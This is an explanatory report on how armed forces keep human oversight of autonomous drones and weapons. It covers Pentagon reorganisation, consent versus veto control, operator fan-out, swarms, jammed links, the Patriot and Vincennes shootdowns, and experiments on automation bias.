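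Assigning responsibility is harder when so many people have contributed. In Areej's example of an adaptive weapon that misidentifies a civilian vehicle, the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model or the authority that certified it could be responsible. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers the problem manageable. Armed forces already distinguish mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to the people who design, buy and test AI systems. This depends on good records, because investigators will struggle to show that an engineer ignored a known fault if nobody wrote it down.

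### Who manages American drones?

The United States is reorganising this work for its uncrewed systems. In a memo of 29 June 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The post covers small drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems, and the AI and swarming software that guides them, according to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026). The military services keep large programs such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

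The manager decides whether a system advances through development and can stop any system from reaching the field. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs* adds that the manager sets and enforces joint technical standards. It is less clear whether the manager can withdraw a drone that crews already use.

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will have a four-star commander. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his speech on 30 September also covered new military job categories and career paths for people who work with autonomous systems. Specialists who stay in the field could preserve knowledge of a drone's faults from one version to the next. Each service will set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*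 (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

The Project Agincourt team is preparing the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, on leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. On 30 November, they wrote that the Pentagon had approved the command's mission. The mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", among other aims, and does not mention human oversight. West and Strasiser set deadlines of 4 December for directing the services on robotics careers and 7 January 2027 for choosing a nominee to lead the command.

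Responsibility for testing is split. The National Law Review associates the portfolio manager with technology development and development testing, and a Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare with operational testing, training and deployment. Having one task force train the crews and run the operational tests could make joint testing easier. But it would also deploy the drones, so it might be reluctant to fail one that commanders urgently want.

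West and Strasiser have promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They want competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems the military buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises with real crews are a good way to find problems that software tests miss. Combat is a poor substitute for exercises, because nobody in combat can count the launchers that a drone failed to find, and a mistaken attack may kill people before anyone discovers the fault.

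In 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30. Military Times, citing a Government Accountability Office report, reports that the office covers 15 of about 110 active programs on one fast-track buying pathway. Hegseth also wants operators and engineers to adapt their drones quickly, which would produce more new versions to test. Other testers may take on some of that work, but they may be less independent of the people who want the drones in the field.

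The command's shape depends partly on Congress. According to the National Law Review, the president can establish a command himself, but the budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed its own robotics command, with dedicated career fields and authority over operational tests. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about congressional support. West and Strasiser say that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

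Mark Cancian, a defence analyst, would prefer an agency that develops systems and hands them to the services. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, he argues that a distant central command should not run drone operations, which need close coordination with the forces on the ground. His model would keep operators close to those forces, but the developers would have to pass on what they know about each drone's faults when they hand it over.

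### Early limits or a late veto?

Most of the work on the rocket-launcher drone happens before it takes off. Santoro argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that human control is also most reliable at this stage. He writes that a last-minute override in combat is the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors, because operators are short of time and information.

Santoro's example is a report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers who see one must judge it by its movements, its timing and how far it departs from local habits. He argues that engineers can in principle build these clues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a person, and that otherwise the soldiers are relying on intuition under stress. He also thinks that leaders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, so that the balance does not vary with each operator's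 nerves. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was failing, but would no longer be the main safeguard against individual errors.

The usual argument for having an operator present is that only someone there can see what the planners did not foresee. For example, an aid group might arrive with a dozen white vans the day after engineers finish the settings. Santoro argues that a situation too new for a model with extensive training data would probably defeat a hurried operator as well. This underestimates the operator, who can hold fire without working out who is in the vans and may only need to notice that something is odd. Holding fire is reasonable if a van is parked, but much riskier if it is speeding towards a checkpoint.

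His argument is strongest against an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". A soldier beside the road could radio the operator that the vans carry aid workers. The operator would then have information that the software lacked, and a late veto could correct its mistake.

Settings chosen in advance can also become unsuitable when the surroundings change. Suppose the software marks 90% of hostile vans and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 vans are hostile, it marks 90 hostile and 18 harmless vans, so one marked van in six is harmless. If most of the fighters leave and only 10 of the next 1,000 vans are hostile, it marks 9 hostile and about 20 harmless vans. More than two-thirds of the marked vans are now harmless, although the software's error rates have not changed. A short time limit on the permission to use the software would make the commander recheck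 the assumptions before renewing it.

Operators watching for systemic failure, as Santoro proposes, might also notice the change. But they would need to see several cases to recognize a pattern, and each case could be an attack on a harmless van. His proposal also depends on people staying alert while nothing seems wrong.

Santoro gives no measurements, so he cannot establish how often early control would prevent more harm than a late veto. His reasoning is convincing for a missile that arrives in seconds, when an operator has no time to learn anything. It is a weak reason to remove the veto from a drone circling a parked truck for ten minutes, especially if the operator can call soldiers nearby. Early limits can make that veto more useful. If the commander keeps the drone away from roads that logging trucks use, the operator will have fewer doubtful requests to judge and more time for each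 one.

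## What can one person approve, veto or supervise?

The operator of the rocket-launcher drone in the earlier example approves each attack. The army could instead have chosen a drone that attacks unless the operator objects, or given the operator four drones rather than one. With either change, a person would still supervise the attacks but might not have time to judge all of them.

### Four ways to divide authority

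Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. For example, a drone finds a truck, sends video to the operator and circles. It attacks only if the operator approves, and does not attack if the operator refuses or does not answer.

Under management by exception, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless a person objects in time. The drone sends the same video with a thirty-second countdown. An operator who sees a bus can cancel the attack, but if the operator does nothing, the drone attacks when the countdown ends.

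The difference matters most when the operator is busy. Suppose four drones each find a truck at the same moment, and the operator needs 12 seconds to judge each truck. After 30 seconds, the operator has judged two and is halfway through the third. Under consent, the last two drones keep circling, and a launcher may drive away. Under exception, the third drone attacks while the operator is still looking at its video, and the fourth attacks a truck that nobody has looked at.

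A force can also have the commander set operating limits in advance and let the drone attack within them without announcing each target. The commander's workload then no longer depends on the number of targets, but that one decision has to cover trucks nobody has seen yet. Someone may still be able to stop the machine, as with the Octopus interceptor, or may not, as with the drones that run Occam's software.

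In the fourth arrangement, adjustable autonomy, authority moves between person and machine as conditions change. The crew of a Phalanx gun hands authority to the machine by switching on automatic mode. Software can also transfer authority by rule, for example when a missile comes within a certain distance or more than three requests are waiting. The rule could also take account of the operator's attention. Lim, Choi and colleagues built a drone control station with functions that respond to where the operator is looking, what each drone is doing and how the mission is going.

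Adjustable autonomy works only if the crew know who has authority at each moment. Mumaw and colleagues (2001) found that airline pilots noticed only one of 32 unexpected changes in the mode of an automated aid. A drone operator who missed such a change might wait for a request that the drone no longer had to send.

A rule that switches the drones from consent to exception when the operator falls behind also lets them act without approval just when the operator is most likely to miss a mistake. A safer rule would send some of the drones to circle at a safe distance until the operator caught up. The army would miss some targets as a result, and the rule would not help against an incoming missile.

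### The levels-of-automation scales

Engineers often describe such arrangements with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea equipment. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used it to design an experiment with drone operators. In paraphrase, the levels are:

| Level | What the computer does |
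|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
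| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

If the operator says nothing, the system does not act under management by consent (level 5) but does act under management by exception (level 6). The change between the two levels is therefore not gradual, even though their numbers are consecutive.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. Software might collect drone video and mark the trucks in it with no human help, suggest a single weapon, and then fire only with a person's approval. A single level for the whole system would hide the fact that nobody had checked the video for trucks the software missed.

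Cummings and Mitchell make a similar criticism of earlier drone experiments. They describe drone control as nested loops, in which the innermost keeps the aircraft in the air, the next follows the route, and the outermost manages the mission and the weapons. Someone or something also has to monitor the health of the whole system. Earlier researchers had given all the loops the same level of automation, so they could not tell which loop's automation had affected the results. Cummings and Mitchell kept the automation of the two inner loops constant and varied only the outermost.

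Giving each function its own level of automation still leaves out much of what determines whether a person can oversee a weapon. Level 6 includes both a system that gives a person thirty seconds to veto its action and one that gives half a second. Level 10 includes both a drone confined for an hour to a valley without civilians and a drone that may roam for a week, because the scale does not account for limits that a commander sets beforehand.

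The scale also doesn't account for how many weapons attack on a single approval. Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công* reports a claim by Rostec, a Russian defence company, that one operator controlled ten loitering munitions at once in a test. These are drones that circle in search of a target and then dive into it. One drone finds the target and sends its coordinates to the others, and the whole group attacks after the operator confirms the target. This is level 5, the same as a single drone that needs approval to attack a single truck. But an operator who mistakes a bus for a launcher has one chance to notice the error before the whole group attacks.

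A level is therefore a useful shorthand for who acts. To judge how safe the arrangement is, testers also need to know how long the person has to respond, how many requests arrive together and what each approval allows.

### Consent and exception in the simulator

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested people who supervised one, two or four simulated drones. Participants worked manually, by consent or by exception, with an automated aid that was always right or right 95% of the time. Consent gave the best results overall, with more targets destroyed per missile fired and the best drone survival. Participants also understood the situation best under consent and worst under exception. But with the less reliable aid, consent took more effort than exception, because people double-checked the machine's advice.

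The advantage did not appear in a second study that Ruff and other colleagues published in 2004, which used two or four drones. Participants rarely used the automated aid under either arrangement, so the study is weak evidence that the two are equally good. When time pressure increased, people working by exception felt busier, while those working by consent reported about the same workload as before. The researchers had expected the opposite, since working by exception is supposed to relieve operators who are short of time.

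The most detailed of these experiments took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the full account. Of the 12 participants, nine were officers or trainee officers and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones on real missions. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Everyone completed one quiet session with seven unexpected events and one busy session with 13. The events included new threats, changes to the target list and drones that had to return to base.

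Three participants used each of four displays. One was a table of text, and another showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. With these three, the participants armed and fired the weapons themselves. With the fourth, the drones armed and fired automatically, and the participant had up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

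The displays made no detectable difference to overall performance in the quiet session. In the busy one, participants who were given recommendations did worst. They could ask for more time to reach a target, and they became so absorbed in rearranging the schedule that they neglected drones that needed immediate help. Participants with the veto scored significantly higher than this group (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than those with the plain table or timeline.

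The researchers cancelled some targets during the mission, announcing each change with a message and a sound, to see whether participants would attack them anyway. Participants attacked eight cancelled targets, one in the quiet session and seven in the busy one (p = 0.034). Each person had about two chances to make this mistake in the quiet session and about three in the busy one, so the error rates were roughly 4% and 19%.

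The report found no significant difference in these wrongful strikes between the four displays (p = 0.878), so its test does not support its summary's statement that management by exception led to more of them. Participants who fired by hand from the text table also made more of these errors than the two middle groups. In the busy session, three people used each display and had about three chances each to make this error. About nine chances per display is far too few to rank the displays. The experiment's evidence that busier operators attack more wrong targets is much stronger than its evidence that a veto is more dangerous than firing by hand.

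The experiment also did not test consent to fire. Cummings and Mitchell describe the display with recommendations as the closest to management by consent, but it only made suggestions about the schedule, and no drone requested permission to attack. Its poor results suggest that such advice can distract operators, but they do not show that consent itself is inferior.

The researchers timed participants' answers to questions from a simulated commander to test how much attention they had to spare. Participants with the veto had less to do, but over both sessions they did not answer significantly faster than those who did everything manually. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who were no longer carrying out the attacks had to work harder to keep track of them.

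Under time pressure, requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that they will consider the decision carefully. Olson and Sarter (1998) surveyed airline pilots and found that most preferred automation to wait for their consent in normal conditions, but to act unless vetoed when they were rushed or the task was less critical. In a simulator experiment that Olson and Sarter published in 2001, pilots who were short of time often failed to notice conflicts before they consented, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

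Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable where a wrong action would do great harm, such as releasing a weapon by mistake, and more suitable for reconnaissance. They counted too few wrongful strikes to establish this, but it follows because a system managed by exception acts if the operator is late to veto it, whereas a system that needs approval waits. A late veto might let a reconnaissance drone waste fuel photographing the wrong farm, but it could let an armed drone kill the people who live there.

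### How many machines can one person supervise?

Early simulator studies reported that one person could control from one to 12 drones, depending on how much the drones did for themselves. Researchers therefore tried to calculate the number from the properties of the machine and the task. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, or how long it performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to an acceptable standard. Fan-out is the number of robots one user can operate at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, give an equation relating fan-out to a robot's activity time and interaction time. They measured fan-out and activity time, then used the equation to calculate how much effort the interaction takes.

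Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the basic formula as:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 60 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 15 seconds. While it flies unattended, the operator has time to help four other drones before returning to the first. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.

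In this example, the operator works without a pause and handles 240 interactions an hour. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each drone takes up 15 seconds of every 75, so three drones would keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four would do so 80% of the time. An army that kept its operators below 70% would therefore assign each of them three drones.

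The basic formula also assumes that a drone never has to wait for help. In practice, two drones may need attention at once, or the operator may not notice that a drone is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits an average of 15 seconds before the operator starts to help, the fan-out falls from five drones to 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1, or three. The drop is due entirely to waiting, since the operator still helps each drone just as quickly and the drones fly alone just as well.

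Cummings and Mitchell used the MIT experiment to estimate how much waiting matters. They divided the delays into time when the operator was working on the drone, time when the drone was queued behind another, and time when the operator had not noticed that the drone needed help. The last kind accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one. In the busy session, accounting for queues and unnoticed problems reduced the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display, so a prediction of ten drones would fall to between about three and six.

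Participants who only had to veto the drones' actions had the smallest reduction, 36%. Automation shortened their queues, but they could still fail to notice when a drone needed a new route. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the need to stay aware of events will always limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. If they are right, faster controls and better autopilots will help less than the basic formula implies.

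These percentages come from 12 people in one simulation, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other tasks. Their formula treats the drones as identical and independent, and they describe the result as an upper limit rather than a forecast. An operator who turns from one drone to another also needs time to remember what the second one was doing, but this time was too hard to measure separately. Squire and colleagues (2006) found that switching tasks slowed operators' responses by several seconds in a game with simulated robots.

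How an overloaded operator responds also matters. Cummings and Mitchell compare two participants in the busy session. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, sent another through a dangerous area and missed six targets. The comparison gives some support to the idea that an overloaded operator should have fewer drones to watch, though two people are too few to establish a rule.

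A high fan-out can be misleading for weapons, because it rises both when machines can safely go longer without a person and when designers stop requiring the person's approval. If the five drones in the example began attacking without approval, each would need the operator less often and the fan-out would increase. The operator would nominally supervise more drones while judging fewer attacks. To avoid this, the army would have to count an unreviewed attack as unacceptable performance when it measures neglect time.

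### One person and a swarm

The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, so an operator can give one order to the whole group. One person could therefore handle many more machines than the formula predicts for independent ones. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the idea with mixed groups of small drones and ground robots in its OFFSET program.

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes how a single person on one OFFSET team, CCAST, deployed and managed the swarm through a virtual-reality display. Before a mission, the team built a plan from a library of tactics and could test it with virtual vehicles. During the mission, the commander assigned tactics to single vehicles or groups, or let the software choose the vehicles. The commander did not have to steer each vehicle, but the team had to do much of the thinking before the mission began.

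Another OFFSET team needed more people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how the team settled into five roles over five large field experiments. A swarm commander followed the situation but did not direct the vehicles. A swarm operator turned the plan into tactics, and a health engineer monitored the network and the condition of each vehicle. The other two roles were field operations officer and field support staff. If a vehicle behaved oddly, the operator could ask the health engineer to investigate or take control of it.

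The two teams show why the phrase "one operator" can be misleading. An army could truthfully report that one person directs a swarm even though several others keep it working. If it removed those people to save money, the operator would have to diagnose faults as well as direct the mission, and interaction time would rise.

Companies have announced similar results in 2026. Swarm Aero (2026), an American drone company, reports that its Legion software let one operator control and monitor seven different air and sea platforms during a US Navy exercise in Florida. It claims that the system carried out the whole sequence from finding a target to assessing the damage, and hit all three targets in live firing. A system that hits only half the time would hit three out of three targets one time in eight. More importantly for oversight, hits measure whether the weapon reached the chosen target, not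 whether the operator could have stopped a wrong choice. The company's listed results include no measure of the operator's workload.

The British Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones, according to the government research laboratory Dstl. The laboratory tested two competing systems in realistic conditions before handing a test version to Army operators. Further trials will run into 2027. Mediafax's *Noul război* reports that an operator of such a swarm can set the overall objective and leave the software to coordinate the aircraft. It adds that in a separate trial in June, British, American and Australian troops launched up to six drones at a time to search assigned areas and send back images.

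Searching an area is a good early use for a swarm, because an operator who falls behind can review the images later. The same operator might not cope if every drone could also request permission to attack. Testers who tried the eight British drones only as a search team would therefore learn little about how many armed drones one person could supervise. To find out, they would have to make several drones request attacks at once, include some harmless targets, and count how many requests expired or went through before the operator had judged them.

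### When the link fails

The operator's answer may not reach the machine, because an enemy can jam the radio link and hills or buildings can block it. The effect of losing the link depends on how the army has divided authority.

Under consent, a drone that cannot receive an approval does not attack. This protects people on the ground from an unapproved strike, but it also lets an enemy stop the attack with a jammer. Under exception, a jammer can block the operator's veto, so the drone attacks even if the operator sees a bus and tries to stop it.

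When a drone will attack at the end of a countdown unless its operator vetoes the attack, a jammed link can block the veto. Engineers can prevent this by making the drone check the link before it acts. For example, the control station could send a signal every second to confirm that the operator can still intervene, and the drone could cancel its countdown if the signal stops for three seconds. But the enemy could then stop attacks by jamming the link. An army that wants its drones to keep attacking through jamming has to give up the veto while the link is down.

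Approvals also go out of date. If the operator approves an attack on a truck and the link then fails, a family may have stopped beside the truck by the time the drone arrives two minutes later. The commander could make the approval expire after, say, thirty seconds, and have the drone circle or return after that. A longer period might be reasonable for a launcher in an empty field than for one in a village.

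Another solution is to keep the link working. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ впервые управлял боевыми дронами в системе роя* describes a test in Oklahoma of Hivemind, software made by the American company Shield AI. One drone flew high and acted as a relay, passing updated orders and coordinates to fast attack drones when jamming blocked their direct link to the ground. The relay could also carry an operator's veto. But Hivemind does not wait for commands, and during the flight it changed the drones' routes and reassigned targets among them without human intervention. Even with a working link, the operator can oversee those changes only if the software reports them and leaves time to respond.

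Some tasks are safer than others for a drone to continue after it loses its connection. Mediafax reports that in September Lockheed Martin, an American arms company, demonstrated drones that form a barrier against an enemy swarm. The company says the barrier held its formation when some of the drones temporarily lost their connection. Holding a position without orders is much less dangerous than choosing a new target without them, so an army could allow the first and forbid the second.

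### When the threat is too fast

Even with a perfect link, a veto is useful only if the warning time is longer than the operator's response time. Suppose the response takes 16 seconds: three to notice the alert, ten to study the target, two to press the control and one for the signal to take effect. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears three kilometres away arrives in ten seconds. The operator's response would come too late, whether the defence system needs approval to fire or fires unless someone objects.

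A better radar might detect the missile at six kilometres, which would give the operator 20 seconds. That leaves four seconds to spare if the operator is free. If the operator needs five more seconds to finish studying another target, the veto is again too late. A force that tests its crews with one missile at a time could therefore certify a veto that fails against a real salvo.

Designers can sometimes give operators more time to decide by detecting threats earlier, showing better evidence, or dividing the sky between several operators. They can also ask the operator to judge the situation before a threat appears, for example by confirming that no friendly aircraft will be in a sector for the next ten minutes. The system can then fire at fast objects in that sector without waiting. If a friendly pilot strays into it, the operator has to switch off automatic fire before the aircraft comes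 within range, because there will be no time for a veto after that.

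## Why do trained operators accept a machine's errors?

An operator who has time to stop a mistaken attack may still approve it. On 23 March 2003, an American air defence crew in Kuwait had about a minute to judge whether an object on their radar was an enemy missile. They fired and killed two British airmen. Accidents like this usually have several causes. Operators may trust the machine too much, stop paying attention, lose track of events, forget how to do the work themselves or run short of time.

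### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots down those it classifies as threats. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the loss of a Tornado, a two-seat combat aircraft, early in the Iraq war. The Tornado was returning from a mission and had just begun descending towards its base when a Patriot missile hit it.

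The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no answer. The crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Patriot's computer displayed the wrong symbol because its criteria were broad enough to fit the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado also fitted them. The battery received no identification reply for two reasons. The Tornado's encrypted identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded.

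The crew could check very little because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The missing answer may have seemed to confirm the symbol, but it was not independent evidence because it was already one of the computer's criteria for a hostile missile.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The training focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including this training, Patriot's broad criteria for classifying threats, and flight procedures that took no account of where the Patriot batteries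 were.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two ways of firing Patriot. In automatic mode, it engages threats by itself unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the threats, and a person engages them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, but in some of the 2003 incidents a battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The ministry's summary does not name the mode in the Tornado case. Its account of a crew who had a minute to decide and then launched suggests semi-automatic mode, which would mean a human was in the loop.

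Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Breaking Defense reports that the Army had already introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control. Two of 11 Patriot launches hit allied aircraft. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the friendly-fire incidents to a series of human and machine failures. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board found that Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software did not suit the mission.

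One reason was that friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the board's figures of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat. As in the earlier van example, most alarms can be false even if the software rarely makes a mistake. A system that detected every attack but mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile would raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged crews to trust its alarms.

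Some of the responsibility for such accidents lies with people other than the operators. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces these accidents to how armed forces develop and buy software. In an earlier Patriot failure, long continuous operation made the system track incoming missiles less precisely, a fault that a more sceptical crew could not have corrected. Technical specialists knew about it and had written a patch, but they gave the patch low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

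The Tornado case is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears. Automation bias means following a machine against other available information, and this crew had hardly any other information. The Army had given them one main source, taught them to trust it and encouraged them to fire before it could correct itself.

### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job for warships and can also fire automatically, but Kahn and colleagues explain that the Navy prefers people to make the decisions. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a radar track, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the friend-or-foe equipment may not be working properly.

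This preference does not prevent mistakes either. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down the civilian airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Later analysis found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew had reported a descending military one.

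The crew seem to have misread the Aegis display rather than disbelieved it. They thought its data showed a descending fighter, so trusting the system more would not have helped. A clearer display might have helped, or a colleague with the time to read the altitude again.

Two accidents 15 years apart cannot show whether the Army's policy or the Navy's is safer. The policies were also alike in one respect, because the 1991 manual tells sailors short of time to assume that a contact that does not identify itself is an enemy. A crew following that advice could have shot down the Tornado.

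### Experiments on bad advice

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by attacking a bus because the software marked it as a rocket launcher, and an error of omission by overlooking a launcher because the software did not mark it. In both cases, the operator relied on the machine's output instead of looking. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) attributes a false American intelligence report about a Chinese ship to this bias.

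In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on advice. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from an aircraft's features whether it was friendly or hostile. They usually then received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

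When given AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer in an estimated 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. The researchers attribute this pattern to people becoming overconfident in AI when they know a little about it, then learning its limits as they know more.

These figures measure changed answers, and some changes may have been for the better. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without advice, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. The curve therefore shows who relies on AI without showing whether that reliance is excessive.

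In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. This time, they counted errors. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the survey group 9.0%.

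Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction between the two.

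Military education may explain the difference, but the researchers acknowledge they cannot prove it. People who choose a military academy differ from other students in many ways. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something the AI had missed.

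Participants deferred far more often in an experiment reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that a mistake could kill children, but did not tell them that the robot disagreed with them in a randomly chosen half of the trials.

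In the first experiment, 135 people in a university laboratory reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, 423 people online reversed theirs 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. Making the robot more humanlike made little difference. People reversed their identification 67.9% of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% of the time when the machine only showed its answer in a text box.

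Deferring was more reasonable than these results suggest. The people who changed their minds had been less sure of their initial answers. The researchers also never told them whether their answers were right, so they could not learn that the robot's objections were worthless. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, the same deference would have improved their accuracy. The experiments show how readily people defer to a machine whose reliability they do not know. An operator who had spent months with a system might treat it differently.

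The cadets' 8.3% is much lower than these reversal rates partly because the researchers counted different things. Holbrook and colleagues included only trials in which the robot disagreed. The West Point figure includes rounds in which a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. The tasks also differed. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could check the visible features against a guide, whereas the symbols in the missile task had disappeared. People may therefore defer less when they can check the evidence themselves.

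None of these studies tested experienced operators on equipment they knew. The West Point results count against Horowitz and Kahn's argument that there was no reason to expect the public to perform differently from the junior personnel who identify aircraft. The cadets were still students, though, and their survey took a median of 12 minutes. In combat, soldiers know that a mistake can kill, which may make them more careful, but they are also tired, frightened and under orders to act quickly. The percentages therefore should not be used to predict how often a drone crew will approve a bad request. The accidents do suggest that military training alone does not remove the tendency to accept a machine's errors.

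### Long watches and rare errors

Watching a reliable machine is dull, and people's attention falls even when they try to concentrate. In Mackworth (1948), people watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. An operator watching a drone search empty roads has much the same job, and may have to do it for longer.

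Outside the laboratory, crashes of cars with self-driving features show that people can stop supervising a machine even when their own lives depend on it. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road safety regulator later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, as the 2024 paper by Kahn and colleagues reports. The number of crashes alone does not show whether these cars are more dangerous than others.

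The rarity of errors is a separate problem that can affect even someone who is fully alert. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything give up each search sooner and are more likely to say that nothing is there.

A reviewer who almost never sees the software make a mistake may become more likely to accept one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was consistently high than with one whose accuracy varied.

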